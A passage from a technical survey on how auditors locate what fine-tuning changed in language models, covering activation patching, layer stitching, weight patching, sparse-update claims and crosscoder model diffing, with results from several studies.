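Todd and colleagues report that 16 directions out of 4,096 recover 91 to 94 per cent of the tuned models' performance. That figure is the patched accuracy divided by the tuned accuracy, and by the same measure the unpatched base model already recovers about half. The restoration formula, applied to the accuracies in the table, still gives 82 and 88 per cent of the gain.

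Neither adapter changed layer 18, so the entire difference there comes from earlier layers. An auditor who relied only on the patching result and concluded that fine-tuning had changed layer 18 would be off by 14 or 15 layers.

The study also shows that knowing the training objective may not help an auditor choose what to patch. The geometry objective acted directly on a set of planes in the layer-18 activations, and training tidied up the circles in them. But patching those planes into the base model raised its accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. The 16 difference directions mainly encode the sum of month and offset, which was not part of the objective. When Todd and colleagues replaced each prompt's values along these directions with the average over all prompts that had the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9 and 60.5 per cent.

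### Crossing early and late layers

Stitching can identify a changed layer if the auditor moves the boundary between the two models one layer at a time. Suppose one hybrid takes its first 10 layers from the tuned model and the rest from the base model, and a second hybrid also takes layer 11 from the tuned model. Layer 11 receives the same input in both hybrids, and the layers above it are the same. If the hybrids behave differently, training must have changed the function of layer 11. The comparison measures the effect of that change when layer 11 receives its input from the tuned layers below it.

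Laubrock combined layers from the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, switching between versions at many different layer boundaries. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German textbook summaries. Laubrock scored them by sensitivity, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity of Apertus from 0.43 to −0.04 and that of OLMo 2 from −0.12 to −0.50. The effect built up gradually over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. Laubrock cautions that weights in early layers can carry the difference into another network even if the model doesn't compute the difference in those layers.

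The effect of a changed late layer may depend on changes in early layers. Zhou measures this with a four-cell test, which runs both original models and both hybrids. Let $U_B$ and $U_T$ be the residual streams that the early layers of the base and tuned models produce, and let $L_B$ and $L_T$ be the two sets of late layers. Both models continue the same prompt until they first prefer different next tokens. At that point, $Y(U, L)$ is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The test then computes

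$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_T) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_T = Y(U_T, L_T) - Y(U_T, L_B),$$

$$C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B.$$

$\Delta_B$ is the effect of replacing the late layers when their input is the base model's stream, and $\Delta_T$ is the effect when their input is the tuned model's stream. If either differs from zero, training changed at least one function in the late layers. $C$ is the interaction between early and late changes. It was −1 for the two-component chain in the second section.

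A large late change does not always depend heavily on the early changes that training made alongside it. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers were about as effective on the base model's stream as on OpenMath2's own. On mathematical prompts, they shifted the margin by 3.430 logits with the base model's stream and by 3.275 with OpenMath2's. The interaction was −0.154, and its confidence interval included zero.

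Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the late layers added 0.759 logits on the base model's stream and 2.439 on the tuned model's stream. Patching late layers only within the tuned models would have shown the larger effect, but not that less than a third of it remains on the base model's stream.

Zhou also ran the test on seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and starting the late layers at layer 19 of 32.

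| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction $C$, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu, after DPO | +1.732 |
| Tulu, final | +2.202 |

The three Tulu models are successive checkpoints of one training pipeline, and the interaction grew at each stage. The stages differ in their data as well as their objectives, so the increase after DPO isn't necessarily due to its objective. But further training does not always create an interaction. When Zhou continued training the base model on computer code or biomedical text, its predictions on those subjects improved by almost 5 per cent, but the interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018.

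In a controlled experiment that removed most of the differences between runs, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or with the answer reversed. One version of each model learned to pick the format from ordinary instructions, and another from made-up codes such as "::DAX::". The problems, target responses and training settings were identical, and every model used the requested format at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

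The versions that learned codes had higher interactions than those that learned ordinary instructions, by 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. The difference was positive for all three random seeds on both models. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already evokes the right format in the base model's early layers, whereas those layers must learn what a new code means. However, two of the three Llama models that learned codes still had negative interactions, and the Llama models that learned ordinary instructions had lower ones. When Zhou scored the target token alone, without subtracting the logit of a competing token, the Qwen difference fell to 2.15, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 0.06.

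Two training runs can teach the same responses but rely on early and late layers to different degrees. An auditor who knows exactly which responses a developer trained for therefore can't infer from them where the changes are. The four-cell test can only show which side of the early/late boundary the changes are on, and the size of $C$ depends on where that boundary is. In the five instruction-tuned pairs, the average interaction was 1.67 logits with the boundary at 40 per cent of the model's depth and 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late.

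### When a patch has no effect

A failed patch is harder to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct add numbers while writing out their reasoning. At the end of the prompt, probes on the activations predicted whether a column of digits received a carried 1 with 71 per cent accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and 74 per cent in the final model. Always guessing the more common answer would have been 57 per cent accurate.

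Dalton then tried to transfer the carry by patching, using pairs of addition problems that differed in whether a given column received a carry. Dalton ran one problem through the early layers of one checkpoint, then patched the resulting activations into the other problem's run, which continued through the later layers of the same or another checkpoint. If the activations held the carry, the digit in that column should change by 1 and the other digits should stay the same. As a control, Dalton also patched in activations from the same problem to measure the disruption from switching checkpoints alone.

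The main version of the patch replaced activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the column's calculation. On 64 test problems, it failed all three checks Dalton had set in advance. The average effect on the target digit was slightly negative for both checkpoints, the models favoured the predicted digit in only 42.2 per cent of cases, and they never produced the whole predicted answer.

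This does not show that later training left the handling of carries unchanged, because the patch didn't transfer the carry in either checkpoint and so could not reveal a difference between them. The carry might be spread over more tokens or layers, or the models might not add column by column as the experiment assumed. In a smaller exploratory test on 15 pairs of problems, the patches did shift the output toward the predicted digit, and it made little difference which checkpoint supplied the activations and which received them. This is only weak evidence that the two checkpoints represent carries in the same way, because the same patch had already failed the main test.

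A patch can also fail because it comes too late. In Laubrock's study, patching the summary tokens' activations at layer 16 of Apertus had almost no effect. Patching the tokens after the summary, which contain the question and the answer cue, raised the tuned model's sensitivity from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. By layer 16, attention had already carried information from the summary to these later tokens, so patching the summary tokens could not remove it. At layers 4 to 12, using the base model's activations for the summary restored 30 to 64 per cent of the difference. This suggests that training affected how the model represents the summary, which patching only at layer 16 would have missed.

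### Activations outside the model's normal range

A patch can put the receiving model into a state that no prompt would produce. In the refusal model, for example, the tuned value of $H_1$ for a request with a score of 8 is 16. Patching this value into the base model gives $H_2$ an input that no real request produces in that model. The result may reveal nothing about how the receiving model normally works.

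Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens even within one model. Suppose a model's normal activations on two neurons lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are normal activations, but combining the first neuron's value from one with the second's from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. They prove that swapping single neurons will eventually produce such states unless the normal activations fill a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes. They also found that three common methods displace activations in real language models.

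Adding a vector $v$ to an activation $h$ is harmless if the next weight matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the next layer computes the same thing as before. Other displacements can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B and contains a neuron computing $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which outputs zero on every normal input. They take the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and add the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to get $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The neuron now outputs 0.5, which by itself switches the decision to A. An investigator would see the predicted switch, although the network never uses that neuron to recognise class A.

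A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling this out would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

Results from some of Laubrock's hybrids suggest this kind of problem. An Apertus hybrid with its first eight layers from the tuned model had a sensitivity of −0.50, well below both the base model's 0.43 and the tuned model's −0.04. A hybrid with only its first layer from the tuned model scored 0.73, above both. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range between their base and tuned models.

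Laubrock checked that the hybrids still predicted ordinary text well, and tested whether they could judge simple factual statements as true or false, a task that fine-tuning had barely affected. Only one of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range on this task, so stitching doesn't disrupt every judgement. But the models were good at judging facts and close to chance at judging authorship, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. A better control would be another task on which the models were close to chance and which fine-tuning had not changed, but Laubrock did not run one.

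Zhou used controls to test two other explanations. Patching a model's own activations back into it reproduced its output exactly, which rules out a fault in the patching code. The two models might store the same information in rotated directions, so Zhou fitted a rotation between their activations on half the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average interaction for the five instruction-tuned pairs changed only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. This rules out a single rotation of the whole activation space as the explanation, but not separate rotations of individual features.

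A positive interaction still has two possible explanations. The late layers may have learned to use something specific that the tuned early layers provide, or they may work less well on any unfamiliar stream. The experiment with made-up codes is the best evidence that the second explanation isn't enough on its own, because the total size of the weight changes was nearly the same in both versions of each model, yet the interactions differed by several logits. The experiment doesn't settle the question for released models, whose training runs differ in size as well as content.

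The month experiment used random directions as its control, which is a weak test for this problem. Sixteen random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.4 per cent of the squared difference between two activations, so patching them barely changes the base model's behaviour. Todd and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They filled the 16 difference directions with the tuned model's values from a different prompt. When the other prompt had the same sum, accuracy was 59.8 and 56.4 per cent for the two adapters. When it had only the same offset, accuracy fell to 19.1 and 13.8 per cent, below the unpatched base model. The gain therefore depends on what the patched values encode, not just on disturbing those directions.

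Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which part of an activation to swap. They add a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the same meaning. In a test on a language model with about 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to normal ones without making the intervention less accurate. The penalty doesn't help when investigators swap a whole activation between checkpoints, because that swap involves no learned choice. Grant and colleagues also have no reliable way to tell harmful displacements from harmless ones. They recommend that investigators report how far patched activations lie from normal ones and repeat each patch in varied contexts.

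## Transplanting weights from the tuned model into the base model

Weight patching removes the main ambiguity of activation patching because it excludes changes that a component inherits from earlier ones. The auditor runs the base model on a prompt with one component's weights replaced by the tuned model's. The component still receives the base model's input $h$, so its output changes by $f'(h) - f(h)$, where $f$ and $f'$ are the component before and after tuning. This change then propagates through the base model's later components.

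In the refusal model, patching in the tuned activation of either $H_1$ or $H_2$ made the base model refuse, although training had changed only $H_1$. Transplanting the tuned function instead makes the base model refuse only for $H_1$, because the function for $H_2$ is the same in both models.

### Scoring an instruction that governs a whole response

Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Weight Patching* and used it to study how models learn to follow instructions. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. They measured whether a model was following an instruction by scoring an internal state. The probability of any single token is a poor measure because an instruction such as "write everything in capitals" affects every token of a long response.

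To find that state, they took $N$ prompts that contain an instruction, $x_i^{+}$, and the same prompts without it, $x_i^{-}$. They ran the tuned model on both and recorded the residual stream $z_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$ at one fixed position. The average difference gives one direction per layer:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[z_\ell(x_i^{+}) - z_\ell(x_i^{-})\right].$$

They then added each direction to the base model's stream and measured how much this narrowed the accuracy gap between the base and tuned models. The best layer was 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest. The direction $v$ at that layer is the anchor. The score $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s stream at the anchor layer on prompt $x$.

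The restoration score $E_w(c)$ for component $c$ is the normalised restoration used for activation patching, except that the base model uses $c$'s tuned weights instead of its tuned activation.

Components above the anchor layer can't affect this score, so Sun and colleagues judged them by how close they brought the model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. The anchor also limits which behaviours the method works for. The method worked for six types of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, but the directions for the other types were too weak to use.

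### Which weights to copy

A neuron in a Llama MLP takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of two weight vectors, applies a nonlinearity to one result and multiplies it by the other. It then scales a third weight vector by this product and adds it to the stream. A neuron transplant copies all three vectors. A head transplant copies only the query and output matrices, because in many current models several heads share one set of keys and values, and copying the key and value matrices would alter every head that shares them.

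Because a head transplant leaves out the keys and values, it misses any change that training made only there. It can also produce an effect when the head's function hasn't changed. If training doubled a query matrix and halved the matching key matrix, the head would compute the same thing as before, but combining the doubled queries with the base model's keys would double every attention score. Neuron transplants don't have this problem, because they copy everything the neuron uses. An auditor who finds a high-scoring head should therefore repeat the test on the whole group of heads that shares its keys and values, copying the keys and values too.

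### A gradient shortcut

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 229,376 MLP neurons, and an exact test needs a separate transplant for each. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from gradients. Let $\Delta\theta_p$ be the amount by which training changed weight $p$, and let $\Theta_c$ be the weights that a transplant of $c$ would copy. The estimate is

$$\widehat{E}_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_{p \in \Theta_c} \Delta\theta_p\, \dfrac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right].$$

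Each weight's gradient measures how fast the score would rise if that weight increased slightly. One backward pass through the base model computes all the gradients for a prompt.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate over the whole weight change. In the refusal model, write $H_1 = wX$, let training raise $w$ from 1 to 2, and use $H_2 = \max(0, wX - 6)$ as the score. At $X = 8$ the gradient is 8, so the estimate correctly predicts a rise of 8. At $X = 5$ the base model's $wX - 6$ is negative, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate predicts no effect, but a real transplant raises $H_2$ to 4 and flips the answer.

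Sun and colleagues compared the estimate with exact weight patching on three consumer graphics cards.

| Model | Exact time, heads | Estimate, heads | Top 20 heads shared | Exact time, neurons | Estimate, neurons | Top 1,000 neurons shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 68% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
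| Llama-2-13B | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

They recommend using the estimate to draw up a shortlist and exact transplants to check it. The check removes components that don't belong on the list but can't add any that the estimate missed. In the largest model, the estimate misses about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

### Middle-layer heads and early neurons

On the capitals task, the components that activation patching ranked highest had limited overlap with those that weight patching ranked highest. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers and some neurons near them, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers.

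Sun and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked components to see whether the model stopped following the instruction, and separately restored them in the base model to see whether it started. Disabling a few middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them recovered little. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons create a signal representing the instruction, and that the middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on. Neurons in later layers, which also had large effects in both tests, turn the signal into output.

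The early neurons seem to work as a group. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set made performance collapse abruptly. Restoring the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons gave the base model a substantial part of the tuned model's ability, but even in the smallest model 5 per cent is more than 11,000 neurons. Neurons found on one task usually helped most on that task, so the six instructions don't all depend on one shared set.

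To test whether the early neurons feed the heads, Sun and colleagues traced backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For each head, they calculated which change to its input would most increase the anchor score. They looked for earlier neurons whose weight changes push the input in that direction, and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had found directly. In the smallest model, the overlap on the capitals task was 78 per cent for the best-matching head and 51 per cent on average over the 20 heads. Across all six tasks, the 20-head average was between 34 and 37 per cent in each of the three models.

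These overlaps are far above chance, but the two methods aren't independent. Both use the same weight differences and the same anchor score, and by the chain rule a neuron's estimated effect through one head is part of its estimated effect on the anchor. The methods would therefore agree to some extent whatever the heads do.

The contrast between heads and neurons may also result partly from the choice of weights to transplant. In the tuned model, the important heads attend more to the instruction than the matching heads in the base model. Attention depends on both queries and keys, but a head transplant omits the key weights. A neuron transplant copies all of a neuron's weights, so the method may understate how much training changed the heads. Llama-2-13B gives each head its own keys and values, so transplanting complete heads in that model could show whether it does.

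### Changes that work only together

Transplanting one component's tuned weights into the base model tests whether they are sufficient to produce some of the tuned behaviour there. The test can miss changes that only have an effect together. Suppose the base model computes $a = 0 \cdot x$ and $b = 0 \cdot a$, and training raises both multipliers to 1. Transplanting only the new multiplier for $a$ leaves $b$ at 0 because $a$ is still multiplied by 0, and transplanting only the one for $b$ leaves it at 0 because $a$ is still 0. Each transplant therefore scores 0, although the two together fully restore the tuned output.

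Instruction tuning appears to produce such combinations. In Zhou's four-cell test, the tuned late layers had less than a third as much effect on the base model's stream as on the tuned model's, so transplanting the late layers alone would miss most of their effect.

A reverse transplant would detect the missed pair. The auditor puts one component's old weights into the tuned model and measures how much of the new behaviour disappears. In the example, restoring the old function for either $a$ or $b$ brings the output back to 0, so both components score 1. But reverse transplants miss changes that duplicate each other. If tuning made two components each able to trigger refusal alone, the model would still refuse after the auditor restored one of them.

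| How the two changes combine | Score of each forward transplant | Score of each reverse transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 |

In Shapley value terms, the forward score is a component's contribution when it changes first, and the reverse score is its contribution when it changes last. If the scores differ, the component's effect depends on what else has changed. Even together, the two scores can miss changes that cause refusal. Suppose training created two pairs of changes, and either pair is enough to cause refusal, but only if both of its members are present. Transplanting any one component then scores 0 in both directions. To find such changes, the auditor has to transplant groups of components, such as all the early layers, and then narrow the search.

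Disabling a component in the tuned model is a poor substitute for a reverse transplant because it removes everything the component does, including anything it did before tuning. A head that both models need to process the prompt would look important even if training had not changed it.

### How many weights training moves

The search would be easier if training changed only a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, updates only a small subnetwork. To test whether training that subnetwork alone is enough, they trained a full model, noted which weights had changed, and then trained the original model again on the same data with all the other weights frozen. They did this with DPO and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps.

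The partly frozen models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. For DPO, they averaged 41.9 per cent over several reasoning benchmarks, compared with 40.3 per cent for full training. For PRIME, they scored 72.2 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 per cent. Most of the final weights also matched to within 0.00001, 94.0 per cent of them for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. Much of this match is guaranteed, since the second run froze the weights that had barely changed in the first. The accuracy figures are better evidence that those weights didn't need to change.

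Later work disputes what the subnetwork is, because rounding to bfloat16 hides many small updates. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. When the trainer sent out new weights, fewer than 1 per cent of the bfloat16 values had changed, compared with 2.4 per cent in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding by Shenfeld and co-authors that the sparsity disappears when training runs entirely in 32-bit precision.

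Separate runs visibly change many of the same weights, and rounding doesn't explain this overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that the changes form stripes along rows or columns of the attention matrices, and that the stripes appear early in training and persist. When they rotated parts of the base model without changing its function, the shared pattern disappeared, which supports their view that the base model partly determines which weights visibly change. Most components have some changed weights, so a list of those weights does little to narrow the search.

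### Networks with known programs

Researchers can check claims about changed mechanisms more directly in networks whose original program they know. Jain, Kirk and co-authors did an early test of this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They compiled short programs, such as one that counts a letter in a string, directly into transformer weights, and trained other transformers on tasks defined by formal grammars. After fine-tuning these networks on new tasks, they looked for the original capability using probes and pruning, which removes selected parts of a network.

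The capability usually survived fine-tuning, which tended to add a small change on top of it, called a wrapper, that made it seem lost. A little further training on a related task quickly brought the capability back. An auditor who saw only the outputs would have concluded that fine-tuning had altered the capability itself.

The researchers knew what program the network ran before fine-tuning, but not what fine-tuning changed, so they still had to infer the wrapper from their tests. Their main networks were small and their tasks were artificial. The experiments show that training can hide a mechanism while leaving it intact, but they don't show how often safety training does this in a large language model.

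### Where a model works and where to train it

Developers sometimes locate the components that perform a task and train only those, hoping to improve performance on the task without disturbing anything else. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that an auditor could not reliably guess a run's targets from the base model alone, because the components that matter before training may not be the ones that training needs to change.

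Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, located the 800 weight matrices most important for a task in Mistral-7B, an open model, and fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but had no substantial advantage over training 800 matrices chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the whole model, located the important matrices in the result, and trained only those in the base model, and this selection did help. The important components had shifted during training, more in attention than in the MLPs.

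They suggest that localisation has looked successful in unlearning because factual knowledge depends mainly on MLPs, which shift less. Their evidence for this is modest. When they trained the model to forget hazardous biology, the forgetting score was 0.736 with matrices chosen by localisation and 0.716 with random ones.

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to predict which weights would matter after training. They trained the model very briefly on 1 per cent of the data, measured how each weight's importance shifted, and extrapolated those shifts. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral-7B after they trained the 20 per cent of weights that each method selected.

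| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random selection | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Important in the base model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Important after the brief run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Predicted to be important after full training | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Selecting weights from the base model helped with arithmetic but was no better than chance for logic. Training every weight gave poor results, which suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from training fewer weights, even if they are selected at random.

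Causal tests may also do no better than much faster methods. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *MechSparse*, used activation patching to decide where to put small trainable adapters in an 8-billion-weight model. The task was to extract names from Swahili text in a strict format. On a scale from 0 to 1, adapters placed by patching scored 0.511, randomly placed ones scored 0.433, and those placed on the components with the largest activations scored 0.539. Patching took about 1.7 hours of computing, while measuring the activations took 19 seconds. In a translation test, no method they compared was reliably better than any other.

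Training can also bring into use components that previously had little to do with the task. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, located the heads that a 1-billion-weight Llama model uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, about 63 of 512. Disabling them cut accuracy by 53 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the same number of other heads chosen at random. They then adapted the model to four related languages with at most 100 examples each. Training heads outside the located set sometimes produced the same accuracy in the new language as training the located heads, but training the located heads preserved the model's performance in Indonesian most consistently.

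An auditor therefore can't find the refusal circuit in a base model and assume that safety training changed it, because changes elsewhere could have produced the same refusals. These experiments show only where training can produce a behaviour when the developer freezes everything else, whereas an ordinary, unrestricted run may spread the change over all the components. Weight patching doesn't require guessing where the change occurred, because it uses the differences between two finished checkpoints.

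Runs that freeze most of the network would also be good tests of the auditor's methods, because only the unfrozen components can be targets. Weight patching scores every frozen component exactly 0, so a test would show how many of the trained components weight patching misses.

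## Crosscoders and the search for features new to the tuned model

Weight patching finds heads and neurons whose new weights matter, but it doesn't show which features the tuned model represents differently. A crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of both models at once, looks for those features directly. It gives each latent, or dictionary entry, one direction in the base model and another in the tuned model. If a latent's base direction shrinks to nothing during the crosscoder's training, the latent looks like a feature that fine-tuning added. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method as preliminary work in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

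### From paired activations to labels

The auditor runs both models on the same text and records the residual stream at one layer for every token. Let $h$ be the base model's activation on a token and $h'$ the tuned model's. An encoder computes one number per latent from the pair:

$$f_j = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot h + e'_j \cdot h' + b_j).$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of numbers:

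$$\hat h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + c, \qquad \hat h' = \sum_j f_j\, d'_j + c'.$$

Here $d_j$ is the latent's direction in the base model, $d'_j$ is its direction in the tuned model, and $b_j$, $c$ and $c'$ are learned constants. If a latent for dangerous requests has the value 3 on some token, it adds $3d_j$ to one reconstruction and $3d'_j$ to the other. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \|h' - \hat h'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j\| + \|d'_j\|\right).$$

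The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token. It adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. If the tuned direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, keeping the base direction adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead measured the two directions as one long vector, keeping it would add only $\sqrt{1 + 0.01} - 1$, or about 0.005, so there would be little pressure to drop it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the joint version does not produce model-specific latents.

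After training, the auditor compares the two lengths. One common form of the relative decoder norm is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(\frac{\|d'_j\| - \|d_j\|}{\max(\|d'_j\|, \|d_j\|)} + 1\right).$$

The score is 0 if only the base reconstruction uses the latent, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if only the tuned reconstruction uses it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) label a latent base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is at least 0.9 (they write "chat-only" because their tuned model is a chat model). A score of 0.9 means that the base direction is a fifth as long as the tuned one.

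A crosscoder can also follow a feature that fine-tuning has rotated, by representing it as one shared latent with a different direction in each model. Such a rotation could make a sparse shift autoencoder's results misleading.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. Almost all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were barely related or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, but did not investigate this in depth.

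### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature shared by both models look unique to the tuned model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty outweighs a small but real contribution. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, it adds 1 unit to the base activation and 4 units to the tuned activation along the same direction. Let $\lambda = 2$, and fix the latent's value at 1, so that the lengths of its two directions express the strengths. A base direction of length $s$ then costs

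$$(1 - s)^2 + 2s = 1 + s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = 0$. A tuned direction of length $t$ costs $(4 - t)^2 + 2t$, which is lowest at $t = 3$. The latent gets a relative norm of 1 and the label tuned-only, although the base model has the feature at a quarter of the strength. With the true lengths, 1 and 4, the relative norm would have been 0.875 and the latent would not have qualified. The missing unit ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

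Latent decoupling splits one shared feature into two latents. Suppose both models represent danger in the same direction, and both activate it on questions about bombs. Only the tuned model also activates it on questions about picking locks, and only the base model on violent film plots. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each kind of text. But a base-only latent for bombs and films, plus a tuned-only latent for bombs and locks, would reconstruct everything equally well. If the feature has strength 1 and its direction has length 1, the sparsity penalties on a bomb question are as follows.

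| Dictionary | L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents, one of them shared | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Two latents, neither shared | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries, but the one with two latents has room for another latent. An auditor who saw that dictionary's tuned-only latent would conclude that training had taught the model to represent danger.

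In a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one tuned-only, with nearly the same direction. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different text. Some features may therefore have kept their direction through fine-tuning while the model began to use them in different contexts.

### Checking the labels

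Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly tuned-only latent is also present in the base model. It takes the latent's tuned direction and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits some other set of vectors $y_i$, one for each token $x_i$:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d'_j \cdot y_i}{\|d'_j\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

To detect shrinkage, Minder and colleagues define $y_i$ as what remains of a model's activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. They calculate $\beta$ for each model and divide the base value by the tuned value. In the shrinkage example, 1 unit remains in the base model and 4 in the tuned model. The tuned direction has length 3, so $\beta$ is $1/3$ for the base model and $4/3$ for the tuned model. The ratio is 0.25, which is the feature's true relative strength. A latent passes only if this ratio is below 0.2, so the test correctly rejects this one.

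To detect decoupling, they repeat the procedure with each model's full reconstruction as $y_i$. Suppose the tuned-only danger latent always activates at the same strength, and three quarters of its activations are on bomb questions. The base-only latent reconstructs the same direction on those questions, so the ratio is 0.75, which is above the limit of 0.5 for this ratio.

Minder and colleagues also changed how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. They used BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann and co-authors developed for sparse autoencoders. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j\| + \|d'_j\|)$ and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ latents are active per token. BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because the two-latent dictionary uses two of the batch's $nk$ places on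 every bomb question.

They trained one crosscoder of each kind on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

| Label | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 tuned-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the scaling test, while most of the 134 from BatchTopK passed. To match the size of the L1 set, Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. More of these passed than in the L1 set, however strict the limits, so BatchTopK did not simply find fewer latents of every kind. The pattern was the same in two Llama models.

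The BatchTopK tuned-only latents were also easier to interpret. Several relate to refusal. One activates on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark disparaging French people, while another does the reverse. Others activate on false statements by the user or on questions about the model's own feelings.

### How much of the chat behaviour the latents carry

A label based on length doesn't show that a latent affects behaviour, so Minder and colleagues tested this with a form of stitching. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the tuned contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The starting gap was the divergence with no latents added.

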